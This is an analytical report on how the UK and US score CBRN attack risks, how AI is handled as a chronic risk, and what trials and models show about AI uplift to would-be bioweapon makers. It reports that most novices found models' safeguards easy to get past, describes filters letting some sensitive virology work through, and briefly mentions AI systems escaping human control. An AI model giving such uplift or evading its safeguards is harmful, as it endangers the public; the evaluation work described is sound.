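Scoring risks on a single scale makes them only roughly comparable, although the government says it allows like-for-like comparison. For example, an attack with a 0.09% chance each year scores 1, while a flood with the same chance scores 2.

Officials use the standard vocabulary of British intelligence to help score malicious threats. In this vocabulary, "likely" means 55–75% and "highly unlikely" means 5–25%. The lowest term, "remote chance", covers 0–5%, which includes the three lowest scores. Analysts therefore need a finer judgement than these words can express to distinguish an attack with a 0.1% chance from one with a 4% chance, and they have to make it about the attacks for which they have the least evidence.

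Officials also score impact from 1 to 5: minor, limited, moderate, significant or catastrophic. They consider seven kinds of harm: to human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, the environment and international order. According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the most severe of these drive the score, so an attack can rank high without killing many people. The American anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people but led to nearly $500 million in clean-up and medical costs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that a "moderate" impact in the 2026 register means up to 200 deaths or costs of hundreds of millions of pounds. The letters would score as moderate on cost, although five deaths alone would put them in the lowest band.

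### Where CBRN attacks stand

The register divides CBRN attacks into three sizes. The government's 2026 guide marks them on its chart only by number, but they occupy three different levels of impact, and presumably a larger attack has a larger impact. On that reading, two of the three have moved since 2025:

| Size of attack | 2025 placing | 2026 placing, inferred from the guide |
| --- | --- | --- |
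| Larger-scale | Catastrophic, 0.2–1% | Catastrophic, under 0.2% |
| Medium-scale | Moderate, 5–25% | Significant, 1–5% |
| Smaller-scale | Limited, 5–25% | Limited, 5–25% |

The April register from Staffordshire Prepared (2026), a group of emergency planners in one English county, supports this reading. It rates the impact of a larger-scale attack as very high, of a medium-scale attack as high and of a smaller-scale attack as low.

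Officials may have lowered their estimate of the likelihood of the largest attacks because they rewrote the scenario or obtained better evidence about the same danger, rather than because Britain became safer. The guide says only that further evidence has strengthened a number of the assessments of terrorist and state threats. Even a fall from 0.21% to 0.19% would move an estimate into a lower band.

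If deaths determine the impact score, the medium-scale attack's move between 2025 and 2026 does not change its range of expected deaths. In 2025 its impact was moderate, or about 40 to 200 deaths, with a 5% to 25% chance over two years, which gives an expected toll of 2 to 50. In 2026 its impact is significant, or about 200 to 1,000 deaths, with a 1% to 5% chance, which gives the same range. The government now describes a rarer and deadlier attack, but a planner who ranks threats by expected deaths would have no reason to move it up or down.

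These scores also help to interpret a more alarming UK government warning from 2021, that a successful terrorist CBRN attack was likely by 2030 (Geneva Association, 2026). If "likely" had its usual meaning of 55–75%, the yearly chance over those nine years was about 8% to 14%, close to the register's range for a smaller-scale attack. However, the warning did not specify the attack's scale, and a reader who imagined a devastated city would have greatly overestimated the danger.

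Hostile states could also use these weapons. The Atlantic Council thinks Russia will probably use chemical weapons in Europe again within the next decade, but considers a biological attack less likely and a large-scale nuclear attack unlikely. The 2018 nerve-agent attack in Salisbury, which the British government blamed on Russian military intelligence, killed one person. Its death toll would place it among the smaller attacks, but the search for contamination and the clean-up took about a year.

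The register rates a pandemic as much more likely than a catastrophic CBRN attack. It includes "Disease X", the hypothetical pathogen that UKHSA leaves out of its own assessment, and rates its impact as catastrophic and its likelihood as 5–25% over five years. In this scenario, up to half the population falls ill. Based on the 2026 ratings, such a pandemic is at least ten times as likely in any given year as a larger-scale CBRN attack.

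### What the matrix leaves out

The matrix rates any impact above 1,000 deaths as catastrophic, so an attack that killed 2,000 people would get the same score as one that killed two million. The largest CBRN attacks matter mainly because of how far their death tolls could exceed that boundary. Suppose the two-year chance of a larger-scale attack is 0.1%. If it would kill 2,000 people, the expected toll is two deaths, no more than the bottom of the range for a medium-scale attack. If it would kill 100,000, the expected toll is 100 deaths, more than the highest figures for the two smaller sizes combined. Readers can't tell from the matrix which death toll is closer to the truth.

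The risk analyst Louis Cox made a more general criticism in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). He argued that a typical matrix can reliably compare only a small fraction of pairs of hazards, and that it can rate the smaller risk higher. His simplest example measures frequency and severity from 0 to 1 and divides each into two levels at 0.5. A hazard below 0.5 on both is rated low, and one above 0.5 on only one of them is rated medium. Frequent hazards in the example are mild and severe ones are rare, with frequency always equal to 0.75 minus severity. A hazard with a frequency and severity of 0.375 has an expected loss of 0.14 and is rated low. One with a frequency of 0.65 and a severity of 0.10 has an expected loss of only 0.065 but is rated medium. Every low-rated hazard in this example is worse than every medium-rated one. Cox called such matrices "worse than useless", since a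 planner would do better to choose at random.

CBRN weapons follow the pattern Cox warned about, since the easier weapons are usually less deadly. The UK's logarithmic scales avoid much of the problem, because a step up in impact and a step down in likelihood roughly cancel out. Two risks in the same middle cell can still differ 25-fold in expected deaths if one is five times as likely and five times as deadly, but that is a modest error for threats this uncertain. This no longer works in the outer bands, because the lowest likelihood band extends down to zero and the highest impact band has no upper limit. The larger-scale attack is in both of these bands in the 2026 placings.

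The UK Cabinet Office says its CBRN scores are averages of several scenarios, which removes more information. If four independent scenarios each have a 1% chance, the average is 1%, but the chance that at least one happens is 3.9%. Impact averages can also mislead if officials average the scores rather than the deaths. A scenario with 100 deaths scores 3, and one with 100,000 scores 5. Their average score is 4, which corresponds to fewer than 1,000 deaths, but their average death toll is about 50,000.

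The reasonable worst-case standard excludes the extremes before scoring begins. This is defensible for an ambulance service, which has to buy a definite number of protective suits and can't prepare for every disaster. It is less suitable for deciding how much the country should spend on prevention, because with a fat-tailed threat the excluded cases may account for most of the expected deaths. The National Academies set a stricter standard in their 2024 work on nuclear risk, which says that a reliable analysis must include a realistic and, in principle, complete description of how harm could occur. The UK government doesn't claim to meet that standard, and instead chooses scenarios that are representative enough to prepare for the consequences many disasters share, such as mass casualties and contaminated buildings.

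Covid-19 tested this approach. The public register of 2017 had one scenario for pandemic influenza, with up to 750,000 deaths, and another for a new infectious disease, with up to 100 deaths. Covid-19 was a new infectious disease, and it killed more than 200,000 people in the United Kingdom. In its first report, in July 2024, the Covid-19 Inquiry found that the government had prepared for the wrong pandemic and relied too heavily on a single influenza scenario. Planners had also concentrated on coping with the deaths and given too little thought to stopping the disease from spreading. The worst-case scenario encouraged this, because its death toll was based on the assumption that little would stop the spread.

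The Inquiry recommended that the government assess a wider range of scenarios and consider prevention as well as response. The 2025 register says that officials have begun to use several varied scenarios. Dividing CBRN attacks into three sizes is consistent with that advice, but attacks of the same size can need different responses. A nerve agent in a railway station and a contagious disease might both kill 2,000 people, but the nerve agent would require decontamination and antidotes within minutes, while the disease would require laboratories, contact tracing and perhaps months of restrictions.

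### AI as a chronic risk

The UK government separates acute risks, which are events that need an emergency response, from chronic ones, which do gradual damage over many years. It classes AI as chronic, along with climate change and antibiotic resistance. It assesses chronic risks in a separate document, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in 2025, and does not score their likelihood or impact on the matrix.

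AI can still affect the scores of acute risks. At every update, risk owners must provide evidence of how chronic risks, including AI, show up in acute events and make them worse. An owner assessing CBRN attacks could account for AI under the existing method, mainly by changing the estimate of attackers' capability. The government's public example is cyber attacks. The guide says AI can automate them, speed them up and reduce the skill they require. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register*, which announced the 2026 register, also linked AI to new entries for cyber attacks on data centres, water systems and the police.

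There are good reasons for handling AI this way. An AI system that helps someone make a weapon is one cause of a CBRN attack, so a separate entry for "AI-assisted attack" would count the same deaths twice. This approach also leaves the assessment with people who understand the weapons. But it makes the effect of AI very hard for outsiders to see. If AI raised the two-year chance of a larger-scale attack nineteenfold, from 0.01% to 0.19%, the score would still be 1.

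A bigger increase would change the score. In GovAI's model of epidemics caused by lone attackers, AI raises the yearly chance from 0.15% to 1.0%. Over two years, the chance rises from 0.3% to 2.0%, enough to move a risk's score from 2 to 3. The score for larger-scale attacks appears to have fallen in 2026, while AI systems became much more capable. Officials may have decided that AI adds little risk, or that other changes outweigh it, but the scores alone don't show which.

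Scenarios in which AI systems escape human control fit less well into this scheme, because there may be no existing acute risk to attach them to. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include such scenarios. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied for the Cabinet Office that the government keeps all the register's risks under review and that the 2025 edition already referred to AI as a chronic risk. None of the additions the government described in July 2026 was a loss-of-control scenario.

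The distinction between acute and chronic risks is weakest for AI. AI capabilities develop over years, as a chronic risk does, but a system that escaped its operators' control and damaged a power grid would require an emergency response the same day. Climate change raises the same problem, and the government solves it by listing heatwaves and floods separately. It could do the same for AI if officials could describe a plausible event in enough detail to plan for it.

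### The American assessments

The closest American equivalent to the British register was the Strategic National Risk Assessment, which the federal government first carried out in 2011 and updated in 2015. It covered the next three to five years. The Department of Homeland Security's terrorism model supplied estimates of likelihood, deaths, injuries and economic loss for five kinds of CBRN event: nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological attacks, and contamination of the food supply with a chemical or biological agent. Numerical estimates can distinguish 2,000 deaths from two million, which the British matrix can't. But the death estimates are secret, so the public gets less information than it would from a crude chart.

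In March 2025 President Trump ordered officials to develop a National Risk Register that would identify and quantify natural and malicious threats to infrastructure. The order was part of a broader policy of giving state and local governments more responsibility for preparedness.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, publishes a separate assessment every year. The *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) concentrates on the most direct and serious threats, mainly over the next year. It has one section on AI, under technological challenges, and another on weapons of mass destruction. It doesn't have to rank floods against anthrax attacks, so it needs no common scale. Its short horizon suits decisions about what the agencies should monitor, but a threat with a 0.1% chance of occurring each year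 will rarely look urgent.

Congress required a much longer-term risk assessment in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022. According to PolicyRisk, a website that explains the legislation, the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency must coordinate the assessment with other departments. Their report must estimate the cumulative risk over the next 30 years, analyse each threat, explain the limits of the analysis and propose improvements. A 0.2% risk over two years, the top of the UK's lowest band, becomes about 3% over 30 years.

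The research organisation RAND did the work for the department and published it as *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis and colleagues, 2024). It covers asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, severe pandemics, rapid climate change and AI. RAND found that the risks shaped by human activity, including AI, had been increasing or might increase over the next decade, whereas people have almost no influence on how often volcanoes erupt. It treated AI partly as something that could make nuclear war or a pandemic more likely, which resembles the British approach. It also considered harms from AI itself, including the possibility that people lose control of their own future. The American assessment therefore lists AI as a separate risk alongside nuclear war, which the British matrix does not do.

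The two countries also assess attacks of different scales. The 2022 Act concerns events that would seriously set back civilisation worldwide. A terrorist nuclear bomb in one city might kill 100,000 people without having that effect, and a dirty bomb certainly wouldn't have it. Among possible terrorist attacks, a deliberate pandemic is the main candidate for both countries' lists.

### What a ranking buys

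The British government uses the register mainly to decide which capabilities the country needs, and it prefers those that work against several dangers. A risk's place on the matrix doesn't determine how much money is spent on it. According to the guide, national stockpiles and expert response teams are meant to protect people in any emergency. Local planners use the register to prepare plans and exercises for their own areas.

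Much of the spending goes to biological threats. Defence Online (2026) reports about £1 billion in health protection measures for a new pandemic strategy and £1.83 billion for a network of National Biosecurity Centres. Laboratories that identify a new influenza strain can also identify a deliberately released pathogen, so natural outbreaks may justify most of the cost.

Other programmes make sense only if an attack or a laboratory accident is possible. The United States, for example, keeps enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population in the Strategic National Stockpile, although smallpox no longer exists in nature. In *It's time to take bioweapons seriously*, Burel (2026), who used to run the stockpile, argues for larger reserves against CBRN threats. He writes that such weapons will become an immediate threat "when — not if", which is a much stronger claim than he needs to justify a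 stockpile.

The American BioWatch programme, which began in 2003, collects air samples in more than 30 cities and tests them for dangerous organisms. A confirmed result can take up to 36 hours after a release. This could still be several days faster than waiting for patients to reach hospital, provided the release happens near a sampler and involves one of the organisms the programme tests for. Hersman and colleagues advise the US Department of War that its rapid adoption of AI must take account of how AI is changing CBRN threats, so future detection systems may have to recognise weapons that current ones do not cover.

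Securing dangerous materials makes an attack less likely but does not limit the harm if one occurs. Governments guard or remove weapons-usable uranium, and British law restricts sales of certain poisons and ingredients for explosives. A US programme required about 3,200 high-risk chemical sites to protect their stocks from theft and sabotage, until Congress let its legal authority expire in July 2023. The lapse saved companies money but may have made the first steps of a chemical attack easier.

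The National Academies found in 2024 that the United States had clear authority and extensive resources for responding to chemical terrorism, and recommended that agencies continue to practise together. But they warned that an attack with mass casualties, or one in several places at once, could exceed the capacity of state and local services. They also thought that the government's growing focus on competition with other major powers might divert resources from preparing for terrorist attacks with these weapons. According to the Atlantic Council, NATO countries, including the United States, have given chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) defence a lower priority since the end of the Cold War.

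The Trump administration's budget request for 2026 proposed dissolving the Department of Homeland Security's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, which runs BioWatch and supports radiation detection in cities, and dividing its work among other agencies. In August 2025 the US health department announced that it would wind down 22 projects on mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. It said it would move the money to safer and more broadly effective vaccines. But manufacturers can quickly adapt mRNA vaccines to a new virus, which is particularly valuable when nobody knows which pathogen an attacker will use.

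*The World Just Became Less Secure*, an opinion article from The Steady State, a group of former national security officials, claims that the United States is less prepared for a CBRN attack than it was a year earlier. The group persistently criticises the administration, and a reorganisation can remove duplication as well as expertise. Its effect on preparedness depends on whether the staff, air samplers and yearly exercises are kept after the transfer, and a national risk score measures none of these.

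## What tests show about how much AI helps would-be weapon makers

To adjust a CBRN score for AI, an official would need to know how much AI improves an attacker's chance of success. Nobody can test that directly without carrying out an attack. Researchers instead put questions to AI systems, ask people to plan attacks on paper, or have people do harmless laboratory work that resembles the dangerous kind. More realistic experiments take longer, so the most realistic ones tend to cover older models. Nearly all published experiments concern biology, which makes them a poor guide to chemical or nuclear weapons.

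### Questions on a screen

The simplest test gives an AI system questions written by specialists and compares its answers with theirs. According to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of the virologists who took one such test, even though they were answering questions in their own specialities. Before then, companies had used poor scores to help argue that their models were safe, since a system that can't answer the questions probably can't teach anyone else. A high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, because a beginner may not know what to ask, or may follow a wrong answer that is worded confidently.

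Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested both people using AI and AI alone. They gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments eight sets of written and computer problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with access to leading 2025 models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four problem sets that experts had attempted. This comparison may favor the novices, because the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

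The models often scored higher on their own than the novices did with their help, so the novices weren't getting all the help the models could give. Most of the novices (89.6%) said they had little difficulty getting information that could be misused, despite the models' safeguards.

Scale AI, which sells training data and testing to AI developers, ran the study with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic preparedness. Both get more work if people take the danger seriously, though neither was testing its own AI model. The results are good evidence that AI can give a beginner knowledge. But nobody in the study did any laboratory work, so it can't show how much of that knowledge a beginner could use in practice.

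### Plans on paper

In planning exercises, participants plan a whole attack rather than answer separate questions. For *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), RAND had teams play attackers and write plans, some with an AI chatbot and some with only the internet. Expert graders found no significant difference in how workable the two sets of plans were. OpenAI ran an exercise that year with 50 biology experts and 50 students, and half of each group could use GPT-4. Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points out of ten higher on accuracy than experts without it, and students with it scored 0.25 points higher than students without it, but neither difference was statistically significant.

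Newer models seem to help more. Anthropic reports one trial in the 2026 system card, or safety report, for its model Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with PhD-level training scored an average of 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone, a ratio of about 1.7. The difference was statistically significant, but the graders didn't consider even the best plan fully workable.

Such scores are hard to turn into a chance of success. Suppose a plan has ten essential parts and fails if any one is wrong. If AI helps a specialist go from nine correct parts to ten, the plan now works, while a beginner who goes from four to six still has a plan that fails. A small improvement in a specialist's score could therefore matter more than a large improvement in a beginner's.

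The developers also have a stake in the results. An alarming score can mean expensive safeguards or a delayed launch, but it is also publicity for the model's abilities. Their trials have often been small, and Zhang and colleagues mention earlier ones with only eight to ten participants. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices. This uncertainty reflects the quality of the tests as well as the ability of the models, since a small trial can rule out very little.

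### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on whether AI helps beginners with physical laboratory work. From June to August 2025, 153 people each attended up to 39 four-hour sessions at a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, so they probably knew more biology than the average person.

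The researchers randomly assigned 77 of the 153 participants to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone worked on five harmless tasks that stand in for the stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them which materials to use, but they could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

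The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI completed all three, compared with five without it.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Grew cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
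| Grew cells, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |
| Typical task, pooled estimate | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The AI group seemed to make more partial progress. They succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and a larger share of them reached every step but one of the 22 that the researchers tracked across the four main tasks. The exception was the final step of assembling DNA, where the models often gave wrong answers.

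Active Site, a research organisation, ran the trial. Its funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, and Sentinel Bio, which supports work on biosecurity. Each had one representative on the advisory board, but neither had authority over the design. The researchers also registered their main measure before the trial began and their statistical plan before they learned who had used AI, which left little room to favour a funder.

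An earlier trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, had only ten participants. Its results tended to favour AI use but were not statistically significant.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean no effect

If AI made no difference, a result at least as favourable to AI as the one Hong and colleagues got for the core sequence would occur about 76% of the time. The trial therefore gives no reason to reject the idea that AI doesn't help novices, but little reason to accept it. Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead. The interval of 0.24 to 2.62 means the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by more than two and a half.

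The researchers had planned for many more people to finish, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. A separate group of specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12.4%.

The pooled estimate of 1.42 combines all five tasks, so it uses more of the data. It gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps with a typical task, and a 95% probability that the true ratio is between 0.74 and 2.62. The researchers added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. A modest benefit still seems most likely, though there may be no benefit at all. A fivefold benefit from those models looks very unlikely for people like the participants.

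Zhang and colleagues' interval for written problems starts at 2.63, just above the top of this one. The two studies measured different things, but the gap is what one would expect if AI passes on knowledge more easily than practical skill.

Some differences between the trial and a real attacker's circumstances would raise the estimate, and others would lower it. The participants could not study outside the sessions, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the models to examine. Someone with a year to practise might learn to use AI much better. But the trial supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and it broke the work into separate tasks, some of them simplified. An attacker would have to find the equipment, connect the tasks and avoid attention.

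Even if AI helped much more in the laboratory, the danger might not rise in proportion. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift.

### The models have changed

Participants in the trial started with o3 and Claude Opus 4. Four new leading models launched while it was running, according to METR, which published an account from a member of the trial team. By September 2026 the leading models included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The result reflects the AI available in mid-2025, and how far it applies to later models depends on why the participants failed.

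Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) investigated this in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, using the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. They focused on the DNA task, which began with a choice that participants could make entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly. Only 12 completed the task, so most failures seemed to come from poor laboratory technique.

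But many of the 56 had requested several options, some right and some wrong. According to the notebooks, only 33 people used the right materials in their last attempt, and only 29 of those also used a suitable method. The 12 who succeeded were therefore 21% of the 56, but 41% of the people who could have succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues, a team from SecureBio and RAND, found that the models had made consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. The older models were also much worse at answering badly written questions, which beginners are likely to ask.

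If better advice had led all 60 people to the right choices and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task, roughly twice the actual number. Assuming a 41% success rate is generous, because the people who chose correctly were probably more capable than the rest, and the analysis covers only one of the core tasks. Still, it weakens the argument that the trial exposed a barrier no chatbot could lower.

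Current models struggle with some laboratory decisions. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested AI agents on 20 real decisions from laboratory records, asking them what to do next. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the marking criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, while three other agents scored between 18% and 30%. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. An experienced scientist could supply such a hint, but a beginner probably couldn't. Each agent attempted each task only once, and the test comes from Gamow Labs, a start-up looking for partners in this work.

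Developers are also building tests that resemble ordinary laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because the polished charts and images in scientific papers may hide the ambiguity of everyday results. Like the older knowledge tests, these tasks measure what AI can do without a human user.

No randomised laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. METR proposes running such a trial about every six months. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, which a large AI company can afford, but it took four people more than a year. If a trial starts when a model is released, several newer models may have replaced that model by the time the results are published.

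### Biological design tools

These trials tested chatbots, while *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a National Academies study for the US Department of Defense, assessed biological design tools. It concluded that existing tools could design relatively simple things, such as toxins and other individual molecules, but not a complete new virus. One reason was a lack of suitable training data. Someone would also have to make any design in a laboratory and test whether it worked.

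Part of that conclusion was out of date within months, because AI design went further than the National Academies had thought possible. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported using AI to design complete, working genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria. Most of the designs failed, and the specialists who produced them started from a well-studied natural virus. The work was a long way from designing a human disease.

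The tools are also hard for outsiders to use. A writer for Transformer with a PhD in neuroscience looked up a protein in the database of one well-known tool and could not follow the technical results. For now, such tools probably give the most help to people who already understand the biology, but none of the trials described here measured how much they help those people.

### What Anthropic found its users doing

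Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) offers some evidence about who would seek AI's help with dangerous biology, which experiments can't show. It covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five biological cases. Anthropic says that, to its knowledge, no private company had published such evidence before.

The users were working scientists in regions where Anthropic doesn't offer its service, and several had links to state institutions. In one case, Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would make a virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The application described civilian researchers, but the work was to take place at a military institute. In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about experiments on a virus with pandemic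 potential. The filters restricted this work to Anthropic's weakest models, which the company judged gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design.

In about an hour, a third user had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on how certain viruses disable the body's defences. The filters allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. The last two cases involved toxins and had largely medical aims. The filters let most of that work through as well, because Anthropic had designed them mainly to keep novices from making known weapons.

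Anthropic does not claim any of these scientists intended harm. The same research can lead to a vaccine or a weapon. The New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, calling this "an incredibly nuanced situation". Anthropic also says the cases are not evidence of an imminent AI-assisted threat. When it reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

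The cases are good evidence that skilled researchers with state links want to use these models for sensitive work, but weak evidence of how much the models help, because nobody knows what the researchers would have achieved without Claude. They also leave out people Anthropic didn't notice and people who used a model on their own computer. Anthropic withholds the names of the institutions and countries, so outsiders can't check its interpretation. Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer advanced biological help is through programmes for trusted users, which suits a company that controls access to its models better than one that lets people download them.

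The company says tests clearly showed that its 2025 models could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user carry out dangerous biological research, but that it can no longer give that assurance for its newer models.

### Skill, materials and motive

Sceptics accept that AI knows a great deal of biology but doubt that a lack of information was ever the main obstacle. Early on, they pointed out that chatbots mostly repeated what a search engine could already find. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that this argument underestimates the difference between getting a complete answer and searching, probably without success, for its pieces, and the results on written problems support him.

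The argument about practical skill is better. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most useful source, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because watching laboratory work teaches more than reading about it. In the AI group, the heaviest users were not significantly more successful at growing cells than the lightest. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping, while the other group became more convinced that it would have helped them.

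The same trial also gives reasons to doubt that skill is such a firm barrier. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because scientists usually learn it from a mentor. Some failures that looked like poor technique began with a wrong choice on a computer. AI can also help people work out why an experiment failed, which may save more time than the original instructions. OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, had GPT-5 improve a routine laboratory method over several rounds, using each experiment's results to suggest the next. OpenAI was testing its own product, and the method was harmless, but the exercise shows how AI might help someone who can already do the physical work.

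People with some training may therefore gain the most. They can ask precise questions and notice bad advice, and they already have some of the skills that AI can't supply. Suppose AI raises a beginner's chance of success from 0.1% to 1%, and a trained person's from 20% to 30%. The beginner has the larger uplift ratio but gains less than one percentage point, while the trained person gains ten. The danger added by each group also depends on how many of its members would try. No published laboratory trial seems to have measured the effect of AI on experienced scientists, and METR warns that such studies will be much harder to run.

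Materials and motive also limit the danger. A chatbot can't give someone a locked-up sample or a reason to kill, and most people with the relevant skills never want to make weapons. These limits keep the number of attempts low, but they don't reduce how much AI helps the few people who do try.

Götting also points out that researchers know less about the operational side of an attack, since most evaluations test whether AI can help someone design and produce a pathogen. Aum Shinrikyo made sarin but released it badly, and a trial limited to laboratory work would not test whether AI could have prevented that mistake.

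## From AI capability to expected deaths

A laboratory trial can measure whether AI makes beginners better at growing cells. Estimating how many more people are likely to die also requires estimates of how many people would try to start an epidemic, how often they would succeed and how many people the epidemic would kill. Researchers have estimated these quantities by building models and by asking experts. Their central estimates imply thousands of extra expected deaths a year, even though such an epidemic would probably still not happen in the next decade.

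### Why small improvements multiply

If AI raises an attacker's chance of completing one step from 50% to 75% and changes nothing else, the chance that the whole attack succeeds rises by half. AI can also enable more people to attempt an attack, or help an attacker choose a deadlier disease, and these effects multiply together.

For example, suppose 10,000 people could release a contagious virus, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year. Of these releases, 20% start an epidemic, which kills a million people on average. The yearly chance of an epidemic is then 0.2%, and the expected toll is 2,000 deaths a year. Now suppose AI doubles the number of capable people, raises the share of releases that start an epidemic to 30%, and raises the average toll to 1.5 million. The expected toll rises to 9,000 deaths a year, but the chance of no epidemic in a given year is still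 99.4%.

### A model of lone attackers

Luca Righetti of GovAI has published a detailed version of this calculation. He considers only individuals and groups of up to five people who make a contagious virus and cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. That leaves out states, larger organisations such as Aum Shinrikyo, and diseases such as anthrax that don't pass from person to person. The model multiplies six numbers:

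expected deaths a year = A × L × O × R × E × D

A is the number of people with a given level of education and enough money for the equipment. Righetti started with the number of Americans who earn each type of degree, estimated how many could afford the equipment, and scaled the result up to the world. The evidence for A is better than for most of the other inputs.

L is the share of those people who could make a known virus in a working laboratory. Righetti had no public trial to rely on, so he combined a survey, an earlier panel's estimates and error rates from other difficult procedures, including surgery. He also estimated that only about 8% of the would-be attackers who spend a month on such a project would spend a year on it. Because most would quit within a few months, AI would have to speed beginners up a great deal to make a large difference.

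O is the share of the people who succeed in the laboratory who could also get the materials, avoid the police and release the virus. For comparison, Righetti looked at assassination plots, large robberies and past attempts to acquire CBRN weapons. In one database, 10 of 48 individuals who sought biological agents obtained them. He set O higher than such records suggest, because anyone who had mastered the laboratory work would probably be more capable than the average plotter. (His report gives beginners 50% in the text but 33% or 26% in the tables, which also mislabel the figure as the share who would fail. Using 26% comes closest to reproducing his results.)

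R is the chance that a capable person tries in a given year, and is the hardest input to estimate. Past plots suggested a rate of about 0.01 per million science graduates, and a comparison with attempts to assassinate American presidents suggested 0.1. Righetti chose 0.03 for graduates and 0.3 for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, who are more likely to think of the idea and expect it to work. Some survey answers implied 100 per million, which he considered unreasonably high.

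E is the chance that a release causes an epidemic. Righetti assumed a 40% chance that any known virus design could start one, a 50% chance that the attacker picks the right design and an 80% chance that it then spreads. The product is 16%, which he rounded to 20%. D is the number of deaths if an epidemic follows, which he estimated from natural epidemics.

### What happens when AI improves

In Righetti's main scenario, AI passes two tests. In a three-month randomised trial, it enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. It also helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of security specialists rates as satisfactory. No public trial has shown a laboratory effect as large as the one he assumes.

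The table uses GovAI's central inputs. Where two figures appear, the second is for the AI scenario.

| | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science graduates | Other people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People (A) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus (L) | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Could do the rest (O) | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Capable people (A × L × O) | 20,100 → 40,200 | 52,000 → 572,000 | 52,000 → 520,000 |
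| Yearly attempts per million capable people (R) | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Expected releases per 100 years | 0.60 → 1.21 | 0.16 → 3.43 | 0.05 → 1.04 |

The three groups together would release a virus 0.81 times a century without AI and 5.68 times with it. A fifth of the releases would cause an epidemic, so the yearly chance of one rises from 0.16% to about 1.1%. Righetti's own figures, 0.15% and 1.05%, differ slightly because he ran simulations that drew each input from a range.

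Without AI, PhDs account for about three-quarters of the risk, although they are by far the smallest group. With AI, they account for about a fifth, and science graduates account for 60%. If this is right, vetting people who work in biology laboratories would deal with most of today's risk but much less of the risk with AI.

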